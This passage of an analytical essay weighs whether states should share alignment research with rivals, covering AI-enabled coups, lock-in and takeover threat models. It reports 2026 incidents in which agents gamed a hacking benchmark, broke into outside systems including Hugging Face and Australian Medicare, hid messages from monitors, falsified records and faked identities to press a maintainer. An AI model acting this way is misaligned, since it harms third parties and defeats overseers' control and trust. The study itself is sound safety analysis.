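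*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), describes how obedient AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power without needing many others to cooperate. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems they supply to the army. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it for hacking, planning and weapons design until nobody could resist. The report argues that this could happen even in established democracies.

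In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include authoritarian power grabs among the dangers of a US government project to build advanced AI and use it to dominate the world. They rate the risk that such a project would lock in a bad outcome as high. The rating is their own judgment, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours halting advanced AI development. But a Chinese or Brazilian planner judging American AI still has to consider who might be giving the orders in Washington ten years after it is built, and the current US constitution is only partial evidence about that.

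Repression mostly harms the rival's own citizens, so a state that counts only its own losses will leave most of that harm out of R. But some of the harm may reach other states. Governments often hesitate to start wars because soldiers may refuse to fight and families may protest their deaths. A government with an army of machines would have less reason to hesitate.

### How a government could lock in its rule

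Lock-in means making a political order or set of values so stable that later generations cannot change it. Dictators have long wanted this, but none has achieved it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make lock-in technically feasible, possibly for millions of years or longer. The paper does not claim that lock-in is likely, and it assumes an AGI that can do every task at least as cheaply as a person.

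They argue that a regime could use AI to replace supporters who might turn against it. Many governments have fallen because their own soldiers or security forces rebelled, or stood aside while others did. If AI systems aligned with the regime did these jobs, nobody inside it could switch sides. A popular uprising would also fail, as long as the regime's machines greatly outnumbered and outgunned the population.

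The regime also has to preserve its original goals. A constitution cannot settle every case its founder did not foresee, and later officials will interpret it in their own way. An AI could study the founder's views in detail and rule on new cases for as long as it exists. Engineers can protect such a system from decay by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of a digit in its memory has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect the system against an earthquake or a bomb.

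An AI that keeps learning may come to value different things, even if the original system is stored perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could restart an untouched copy of the original for each important decision, have other AIs supervise the ones that learn, or have systems with slightly different experience vote on questions. A regime that cared only about preserving its values could ban any line of thought that might change them, including most of philosophy, and could even stop technological progress.

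Succession is another weakness of dictatorships, because a new ruler may have other ideas, as Mao's and Stalin's successors did. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems do not age, so a regime run by them would avoid this problem. But Anders Sandberg has estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be right, because most dictators lose power for other reasons before old age removes them. If Sandberg is right, loyal enforcers would do more to keep a regime in power than an immortal ruler would.

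A regime with loyal machines in one country would still be open to pressure from the outside world. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Caplan also argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. The claim about millions of years depends on a much stronger assumption, that an institution has uncontested military and economic dominance over the world or that most of the major powers agree to create it. The institution would then need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a comparable power or escaping into space.

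Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a regime could use AI to store its goals and suppress opponents, but less sure that people can align AI systems and keep their values from drifting. Their doubt seems justified. Majority voting among AI systems removes independent errors, but systems trained the same way may share a flaw and all vote for the same mistake. A regime would also have trouble testing for a fault that takes a century to appear.

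A government could work towards permanent rule gradually. It could begin by protecting itself for a few decades, which most rulers would like to do anyway, and strengthen that protection as its technology improved. The same methods could also protect something worth keeping, such as free elections or a ban on certain weapons. Lock-in is dangerous because a government might choose to preserve something harmful, and because nobody could correct its choice later. Whether a permanent dictatorship would be worse than takeover by an AI is a further moral question.

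### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

The highest estimates of R assume that whoever controls the best AI can dominate everyone else. The reasoning is that AGI could do most work, including research. A country with millions of AI workers would make scientific progress much faster than its rivals, grow richer, and use its wealth and technology to build weapons that nobody could match. If AI also improved AI, a lead of a few months might soon become enormous. Barnett and Scher take this scenario seriously, but they still list converting an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a difficult task, separate from getting the lead.

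Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people too readily assume that the state with the most advanced AI could defeat its rivals. They imagine AI progress as numbered levels. A state at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but it does not follow that it could defeat one at level 29. If a decisive advantage requires a large gap, the state that finishes first must also stop all others from catching up.

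With current security, state hackers can probably steal a leading company's model. On a common five-level scale of security, where the fifth level can stop the best-resourced state attackers, most experts put AI companies at level 2 or 3. A competitor can also learn from a model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. According to The Next Web, it attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one of them, Moonshot AI. Beijing has rejected similar accusations from American intelligence agencies. If Anthropic is right, companies lose some of their lead by selling access to their models. A government could prevent this by keeping its best AI secret, but it would still have to worry about theft and sabotage.

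Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, because a state that can destroy its enemy's cities is hard to conquer, however clever the enemy's AI. To disarm it, the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons at once. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker's AI has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is only about 35%. Even at 99% each, there is almost a one-in-ten chance that at least one escapes. These figures assume that the searches are independent, which would not hold if a breakthrough in detection revealed every submarine at once.

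Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe how AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Better intelligence could locate warheads and submarines, fast autonomous weapons could attack command systems, and AI advisers could shorten the time leaders have to think. Each would push governments to launch sooner, on weaker evidence. An AI that gave the rival's generals false confidence in a first strike might be as dangerous as one that could actually disarm the other side. R should therefore include a higher risk of nuclear war even if nobody gains a decisive advantage.

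People usually answer the sceptics by pointing to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a small lead becomes a gap of many levels before anyone can respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would leave little time for precautions, so the leader might lose control of its own system, and then no government would have a decisive advantage. In the formula, very fast progress may raise R, but it probably also lowers p. Some danger remains, because a government might be lucky or might already have solved alignment with somebody's help. An explosion could then give it the decisive advantage that the hawks fear.

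Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim that any of these points is conclusive. Together, the points make a good case that a lead of a few months would not be decisive while several states have nuclear weapons and strong AI of their own. The case is weaker for a lead of several years. The forum commenter mentioned earlier expected a Chinese AGI to follow an American one within a year, which is closer to a lead of a few months.

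### A stronger rival and a rival that rules everyone

People who argue about whether a rival's controllable AI is preferable to its uncontrollable AI often have different outcomes in mind. Some imagine a rival that spies better, has a stronger army and bullies its neighbours, while others imagine one that governs the planet. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, losing the race would be much less terrible if the rival did not gain a decisive advantage, because other countries could resist together and might catch up. They would have no such chance against a world government with AI that obeys it.

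R is the average harm of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances. Suppose that a rival that rules everyone does 90 units of harm, on the scale where an uncontrolled AI does 100, and that a rival that is merely stronger does 15 units to a distant state and 50 to an exposed neighbour. The table shows R for both states as the chance of a decisive advantage changes. It also shows how high q must rise before help does more harm than good, using the starting values and rise in p from the earlier example.

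| Chance of a decisive advantage | R, distant state | Help raises harm if q ends up above | R, exposed neighbour | Help raises harm if q ends up above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 | 0.81 | 54 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 0.61 | 70 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 82.5 | 0.53 | 86 | 0.52 |

The numbers are invented, but other numbers would give the same pattern. The result for the distant state depends almost entirely on whether an AI lead is decisive, and R almost quadruples between the first row and the last. The neighbour has a lot to lose whether or not the lead is decisive.

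The table also shows that the hawkish ranking, in which R is larger than D, holds only if the rival is likely enough to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a government believes that living under its rival's world rule would be worse than an uncontrolled AI, and puts the harm at 120. If the harm from a merely stronger rival is 15, R passes 100 only when the chance of a decisive advantage is above about 81%. For the exposed neighbour, the figure is about 71%. So a hawk must believe both that the worst case is worse than an AI disaster and that a rival with a controlled AI would probably bring it about.

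Reasons to doubt that AI will bring decisive power may lower D as well as R. If a shortage of factories kept a government's AI from quickly building an army, an equally capable AI acting for itself would face much the same limit. Nuclear deterrence is different because it works by threatening cities and people that a government wants to keep, and an uncontrolled AI might have neither.

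## How far the harm from an uncontrolled AI spreads beyond its maker

In most of the examples so far, D, the harm from a rival's uncontrolled AI, was 100. That figure suits an AI that kills or subjugates everyone. Most failures would be much smaller, and some of the damage would stay in the country that built the AI. The state making the comparison feels only what reaches it:

D = total harm × the share that reaches the judging state

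Spillover is the harm that falls outside the country that built the AI. It is spread across many countries, so one country's share can be small even when the spillover is large. Suppose a failed Chinese AI does 40 units of harm, 30 of them abroad. If the United States suffers 40% of this spillover and Brazil suffers 10%, D is 12 for the United States and 3 for Brazil.

How far the harm spreads depends mainly on how capable the AI is. A weak system may harm only the institution that runs it, a stronger one may act on other people's computers, and a superintelligence may take control everywhere. R, the harm from an equally capable AI that obeys the rival's government, also grows with capability, but not at the same rate as the harm from an uncontrolled one. A state can therefore reasonably fear a rival's controlled AI more at one level of capability and its uncontrolled AI more at another.

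### Failures inside the rival's own institutions

Suppose a rival's army lets an AI run its supply depots, and the AI sends fuel to the wrong bases while reporting that all is well. The army becomes weaker and its neighbours lose almost nothing. Suppose the failure does 30 units of harm, 28 to the rival and 2 to the state making the comparison. If that state counts every ten units of damage to its rival as one unit of gain, its D is 2 − 2.8, or −0.8, so it would rather the rival deployed this AI than none. An obedient AI of the same ability would strengthen the army, so R is above zero. A hawk who withholds alignment research from a rival with AI like this is consistent, although the calculation leaves out the welfare of the rival's soldiers and citizens.

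OpenAI's agents caused some damage of this kind in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May in Artifactory, an internal service they used to install software. Their heavy use of the service knocked it out on 4 July, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI then put its largest planned training run on hold. A Chinese planner who wants American AI to advance slowly could count the delay as a gain.

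The planner should not rely on such gains, because a rival that sees what went wrong can fix it. Failures also cross borders when the institution handles something dangerous. When the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl failed in April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. An AI running a reactor, a dam on a shared river or a virus laboratory could cause similar harm abroad.

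A state that withholds help also cannot choose the size of the failure. Suppose the rival's AI has a 90% chance of failing without harming outsiders (D = −0.8), an 8% chance of spreading across networks (D = 12), and a 2% chance of taking over (D = 100). The average D is about 2.2, so the hawk should expect a loss. The chance of a spread across networks alone cancels the gain from harmless failures, and the small chance of takeover accounts for most of the loss.

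### Agents that act on other people's systems

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly broke into computers whose owners had no part in the agents' work. The largest case, the break-in at Hugging Face in July, began with ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems on which OpenAI was testing its models. To solve a problem, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve secret data called a flag. Some of the problems may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

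The agents looked for ways to cheat rather than give up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They worked out within hours how to produce the flags. They then wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer ran no such check.

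The agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and using login credentials that its users had left exposed online. They also took control of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials but did not tamper with the public models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its AI-assisted monitoring, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs.

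OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the case is weak evidence of harm crossing borders. The lesser-known case of DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, is clearer evidence. According to independent researchers cited by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to use.

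An OpenAI agent also got into a foreign government's system in June, while looking up how much the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that when the normal route failed, the agent found a vulnerability in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of Australia's public health insurance system. It used the vulnerability to open internal files, though not individual patient records. Other agents used an exposed access key to get into a Victorian health reporting system. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access in a later review and told the Australian government on 10 September. The published accounts do not describe anyone stopping the agent while it was working.

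The Medicare breach did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is in one way more worrying, because nobody had asked the Medicare agent to hack anything. Agents in ExploitGym were told to hack something, so they only had to pick the wrong target. The Medicare breach also caused political trouble out of proportion to the data involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worry in Canberra, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its first responses "fell short". Australia is an American ally, and a government that already distrusted American intentions would probably have reacted more strongly.

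Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search for similar cases among the company's own models. A review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Three organisations were affected in total. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

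- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, among them a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials stolen from the scanner to go further into that company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package.
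- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped of its own accord when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack. It does not name the organisations or their countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether these attacks crossed a border.

A test in Britain produced the most deliberate deception. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public project on GitHub, an American platform for sharing software.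 It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through the anonymity network Tor and shut down every run within an hour.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior". The label fits because a genie grants a wish as worded, by means the wisher never wanted. The agents mostly pursued tasks that people had given them, and eventually people stopped them or their runs ended, so they were not uncontrolled AIs in the full sense.

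### How much these incidents add to D

Total harm was low. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and the other victims mostly had to close security holes and replace credentials. But a high share of the harm fell on outsiders. Apart from OpenAI's outage, repairs and research delays, nearly all the damage was to organisations that had no part in building or testing the models. There is no particular reason to expect an agent that reaches the internet to stay in the country where it started. If this pattern holds for more capable agents, D would grow roughly in line with total harm.

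The conditions were unusual, however. Anthropic's incidents arose from misconfigured tests. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. OpenAI ran its tests without many of the protections in its customers' systems. It later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It is therefore reasonable to expect few incidents if governments deploy AI with such protections, but not if a rushed military programme skips them.

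All the models in these cases were American, and the disclosures came from American companies, a British agency and outside researchers. The cases are therefore little evidence of whether Chinese systems do the same more or less often. Washington has to estimate D from its own companies' failures, while Beijing can read them as direct evidence about its rival. During the clean-up, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released for anyone to run.

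For a state with valuable secrets, an AI that obeys a hostile government is probably worse than an uncontrolled one at this level of capability. The GTG-1002 hackers described earlier were spying, so whatever Claude stole went to people who wanted to use it, whereas OpenAI's agents stole things that were useful for passing a test. The uncontrolled AI may be worse for a small country with few secrets, because no spy agency would bother to target the country but a stray agent might still damage its hospital records.

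That comparison holds only if defenders can keep stopping the stray agents. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A government can also call off its own hackers as part of a deal, but it could not call off agents that had escaped its control. If agents became harder to stop, uncontrolled ones could become the greater danger, even to a state with many secrets, well before AI came close to superintelligence.

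### War by malfunction

Nuclear warning systems are an exception to the idea that an unreliable AI mainly hurts its owner. If such a system wrongly reports an attack, its owner may fire at the state that was hoping for the malfunction, even if no AI has taken over anything.

Simpler machines have already raised false alarms that could have started a war. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on the screens of American warning centres as a real Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing unusual. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. In both cases, people had a way to check the machine and enough time to do it.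 An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so an AI that summarised the evidence badly, or presented a guess as a certainty, could use up most of the time for checking.

Alignment would not be enough to prevent this. Anthropic points out that whether an action is harmful can depend on how well the model understands its situation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An AI in a warning centre could serve its government faithfully and still mistake an exercise for an attack or the reverse. A rival could also deceive it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "fog of war machine", an AI that hides a state's intentions behind elaborate deceptions. They also think armed forces increasingly need AI in command and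 control, provided they add it carefully.

A small risk of nuclear war is enough to outweigh the hawk's gains. Suppose an unreliable AI in the rival's warning system adds a 0.1% chance of nuclear war per year, and such a war would do 80 units of harm to the state making the comparison. Over twenty years, the added chance is about 2% and the expected harm is 1.6 units, twice the 0.8 units the hawk gained from the rival's badly run supply depots. An AI that made the rival's warnings more accurate would make both sides safer, so R could even be negative for this use. But if the AI helps the rival find submarines or plan a first strike, its reliability makes the other side less safe.

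AI agents that break into military networks could also start a war if the intrusion is mistaken for a deliberate attack. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model it was or who was behind it. It reported the break-in to the police, and OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese missile command's network, officials in Beijing might have spent those five days assuming that the United States was attacking them, and might not have believed OpenAI's admission.

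### Takeover by a superintelligence

A superintelligence that took control everywhere would harm every country. Extinction cannot be divided into shares, because each state would lose everything it has. D is therefore 100 for the United States, China and Brazil, whoever built the system. Barnett and Scher think loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They argue that developers barely understand how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them.

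Many people doubt that an AI could take over at all. Their strongest argument is that takeover requires a long chain of events, none of which has happened. The AI must acquire aims that conflict with people's, hide them during testing, escape from the computers it runs on, gain power over the physical world, and then defeat every government at once, along with the AI systems those governments still control. Even if each of these five steps had a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. Until late in the process, the AI would also depend on people to supply electricity, replace chips and repair machines, and those people could stop doing so.

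The 2026 incidents give the sceptics some support. Anthropic found no evidence that any of its models had pursued a goal of its own. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's agents got in one another's way, some refused to take part after seeing what the others were doing, and hundreds spent days on a check that did not exist. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number and failed at all of them, so it was a long way from being able to overthrow a government.

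Those who take the danger seriously reply that the five steps are not independent. A system clever enough to hide its aims from its makers would probably also be good at escaping and at winning people over, so multiplying five 50% chances together gives too low a figure. Developers may also build many such systems over many years, and only one of them would have to succeed.

They add that an AI can be dangerous without hating people or starting with a strange goal. Access, money and information help with almost any task, and an AI cannot finish a task after someone switches it off. Some of OpenAI's agents showed early signs of this when they stopped working on their own problems and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and people cannot oversee an AI through records it can rewrite. METR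 found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. That figure is rough because METR's investigators had to rely heavily on often-unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts.

An AI could pay or persuade people to act for it in the physical world, or deceive them into doing so, as AISI's agent tried to with its invented identities. It could also copy itself to computers in several countries, so that cutting the power in one country would not stop it.

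The sceptics are right about the systems of 2026. The incidents do not show that takeover is possible, since people contained them and none of the agents tried to take over. But the incidents are equally poor evidence that a superintelligence would fail to do so, because it would supposedly plan far better than these agents or the people who caught them. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is reassuring about agents that write down plans such as attacking a third party, but less so about an AI that understood the monitoring and planned around it.

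Hawks, however, have less room for scepticism than other people. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence because whoever has it could defeat any army. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is. But if a superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, they argue, losing control of it would threaten the existence of the state that built it. It would threaten the rival's existence for the same reason. Someone who sets R high because superintelligence would be decisive cannot then set D low on the grounds that an AI could never overpower a modern state.

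The table applies this to the two states from the previous section. D is 100 if the AI is strong enough to overpower everyone and 12 if it is not. R keeps its earlier values, which are 90 if the rival rules the world and, if the rival is merely stronger, 15 for the distant state and 50 for the exposed neighbour.

| Chance that the AI could overpower everyone | D, both states | R, distant state | R, exposed neighbour |
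|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.8 | 22.5 | 54 |
| 50% | 56 | 52.5 | 70 |
| 90% | 91.2 | 82.5 | 86 |

At a 10% chance, both states have more to fear from the controlled AI. The distant state has more to fear from the uncontrolled AI once the chance passes about 23%, because the rival's ordinary power hardly affects it. The neighbour suffers from a stronger rival in any case, so its threshold is higher, at about 79%.

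All of this assumes that an uncontrolled AI able to overpower everyone would do so. If there is only an even chance that it would, and it otherwise does 12 units of harm, D in the bottom row falls from 91.2 to 51.6, and both states again have more to fear from the controlled AI. The distant state would have more to fear from the uncontrolled AI only if the chance exceeded about 89%. The threshold is that high because the example treats world rule by the rival as nearly as bad as takeover by the AI, with 90 units of harm compared with 100. If the rival's rule did 50 units of harm instead, the threshold would fall to about 44%.

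## Lasting rule by a rival compared with takeover by an AI

The distant state's answer depended heavily on how much harm it expected if its rival ruled the world. The examples put this harm at 50, 90 or 120 units, against 100 for takeover by an AI. The choice among these figures is partly moral, because it ranks the worst case for controllable AI, in which a rival government rules everyone for good, against the worst case for uncontrollable AI, in which an AI takes over and answers to nobody.

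### The case that human takeover is worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. He leans towards thinking that the human takeover would be worse, though many people who worry about AI assume the opposite. He calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions.

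Davidson starts with today's models, which he finds nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He attributes this to what training rewards. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these gave them an advantage, and people still benefit from bad behaviour when nobody catches them. Developers reward an AI for appearing kind and helpful. They can also watch it far more closely than society watches a person, and can even read some of its reasoning. He therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

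However, a usurper would not be a randomly chosen person. Davidson expects a usurper to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of remorse). Such a person might torture enemies out of revenge or sadism, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no motive to do so. A usurper might also make disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats, while an AI able to take over would be extremely competent. But a usurper who followed an AI's advice could avoid them. Davidson also allows that ruthless people often behave badly to get ahead, so one who already ruled a world of plenty might treat others better.

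Davidson's main doubt concerns future training. Developers may train AI mostly on tasks that software can score, such as programming. This would reward drives like using resources efficiently, finishing on time and ignoring anything the task doesn't require. An AI with such drives might fill the future with things of almost no value to people, although Davidson expects that some training in kindness would still leave a good deal of value.

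The incidents of 2026 make this doubt more serious, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on automatically scored tasks. Experiments where models play sharing and cooperation games are a little more encouraging. A commenter who had looked at several of these experiments guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Western person and that most other models were about the same or slightly worse. But the models had no money or safety at stake, so they gave up nothing by being generous.

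### The AI that takes over is not the average AI

The main reply to Davidson is that any AI that takes over is one whose alignment failed. Suppose developers might build any of 100 AIs, and the average person scores 50 on a scale of kindness. Ninety of the AIs score 80 and never seize power. The other ten are indifferent to people, score 0 and seize power when they can. The average AI scores 72, which is kinder than the average person, but every AI that takes over scores 0, so a human usurper who scored only 20 would be kinder than any of them.

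Davidson anticipates this reply and agrees that it makes AI takeover look worse. He thinks the effect is moderate, because a takeover mainly shows that developers failed to make the AI accept correction and respect the law. An AI without that restraint might still have good aims and seize power because it expected to run the world better than people do. If five of the ten AIs that take over had good aims and scored 80, and the rest scored zero, the ten would average 40, twice the usurper's score. The two kinds of takeover score the same when a quarter of the AIs are benevolent. Much of the disagreement is about whether the benevolent share would be large or close to zero.

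Several people in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* expected it to be close to zero. One argued that a very capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, since good behaviour earns rewards and bad behaviour leads developers to change it. Good behaviour in training would therefore not show whether an AI was kind or only waiting to act differently. Another pointed to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended. For example, a system trained to identify tumours in photographs may instead learn to identify the rulers that doctors place beside them.

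Davidson doubts that an AI's goals would be so alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI systems both learn, so an AI would probably care about things that people recognise. This answers only part of the objection, because a superintelligence devoted to something everybody recognises, such as measuring sticks, could still be no use to us.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. He thought it would be easy if developers only trained models on text and a small amount of human feedback. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding successful results, as OpenAI did with its o1 model, and thought this would make AIs that took over more likely to have bad values.

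Another response appears to come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress whom Davidson thanks for early comments. He observed that people were reading "might be" in the title as "will be". After considering the arguments, he thought human takeover would be better on average, but he was significantly uncertain. He recalled that the question came up often when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how the future could contain extreme suffering.

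A commenter in the discussion argued that a state deciding whether to share research should compare worlds where alignment barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds, since those are the worlds that extra research can change. An AI whose alignment barely fails may keep some human values, so the harm that sharing research prevents could be smaller than the average harm from an uncontrolled AI. It could also be larger, because an AI with a distorted idea of kindness might keep people alive and permanently drugged.

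The selection argument is strong enough that we can infer little from the polite behavior of today's chatbots about an AI that would take over. It does not weaken Davidson's point about cruelty, because an indifferent AI might kill everyone but would not want revenge.

### From a lone usurper to a government

Davidson's usurper has decided to seize the world, which shows that he is unusually ruthless. A government that accepts help with alignment has not made that decision. It already rules its own country and may only want an AI that its army can rely on. If that AI later gave the government power over everyone, the power would go to whoever was in office at the time. They would be more power-hungry than average, because politics favours such people, but probably less so than someone who had plotted to rule the world. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*,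 a LessWrong post from June 2026, applied the point about political selection to American presidents as well as Chinese leaders.

Governments also have successors, who may hold different values. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney (OscarD, 2025), who works on international AI governance, considered what the Chinese Communist Party might do with control of the future. The commenter titotal objected that Delaney treated the party's present values as permanent, although the outlook of China's leaders had changed massively several times in the past century. Delaney replied that a superintelligence could fix a ruler's values in place unless the people in power chose to let them develop.

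A leader with an obedient AI may no longer need colleagues, so a government can also turn into rule by a lone usurper. Davidson's argument therefore applies to a state in proportion to the chance of this happening. Suppose a usurper scores 20 for kindness, an ordinary authoritarian government scores 45, and there is a 40% chance that one person ends up in sole charge. The expected score for the rival's rule is then 35. To match it, about 44% of the AIs that take over would have to be benevolent, compared with 25% to match a usurper. Institutions strengthen the case for preferring the rival's rule only if they survive the arrival of obedient AI.

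### The chance of recovery

In the discussion of Davidson's note, someone argued that a dictator who killed most of humanity and disempowered the rest would be about as bad as extinction. A commenter replied that a dictatorship, unlike extinction, may end, and the survivors' descendants might one day live well.

To see how much this matters, give extinction a score of 0 and a good future a score of 1. Let r be the chance that the dictatorship eventually gives way to a good future, and let L be the score if it lasts for ever. A negative L means that the world under lasting rule is worse than an empty one. The dictatorship is worth

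r + (1 − r) × L

The dictatorship is better than extinction whenever r + (1 − r) × L is more than 0. If r is 20%, L has to be above −0.25, so the dictatorship is preferable even if lasting rule is worse than an empty world by up to a quarter of the value of a good future. If r is 50%, L only has to be above −1. If r is 1%, the limit is about −0.01, and the choice depends almost entirely on whether lasting rule would be better or worse than an empty world.

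The years of dictatorship may also do lasting damage. If that damage halves the value of the good future that follows, a 20% chance of that future contributes 0.1, and the limit for L rises from −0.25 to −0.125.

These scores can be converted to the earlier scale of harm. Suppose the future would certainly be good if the rival deployed nothing. Extinction then does 100 units of harm, and with r at 20%, the three figures for world rule by a rival correspond to these values of L:

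| Harm from the rival's world rule | Score if that rule lasts for ever (L) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.375 |
| 90 | −0.125 |
| 120 | −0.5 |

A hawk who chooses 120 and accepts a 20% chance of recovery must therefore believe that lasting rule would be about half as bad as a good future is good. This is a much stronger belief than that the rival's government is cruel or that dissidents would be miserable under it, because it implies that the world as a whole would be better off empty than under that rule.

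Past dictatorships suggest a high r, since they have all ended or at least changed a great deal. But loyal machines and control of the whole world could remove the usual causes of a dictatorship's fall. The conditions that make a rival's rule most frightening also make recovery least likely, so it would be a mistake to combine the largest estimate of the rival's power with a high estimate of r.

### If an AI takeover is not extinction

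An AI that took over might leave people alive, because it saw no need to kill them or had some leftover concern for them. It might also build a valuable civilisation of its own. Let A be the average score of an AI takeover. If there is a 70% chance of extinction, which scores 0, a 20% chance that people survive in a world worth 0.2, and a 10% chance of an AI civilisation worth 0.6, then A is 0.1.

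The dictatorship's value now has to exceed A rather than 0. The table shows how low L can go before AI takeover becomes the better outcome.

| Chance that the dictatorship gives way to a good future | A = −0.2 | A = 0 | A = 0.1 | A = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.26 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 20% | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
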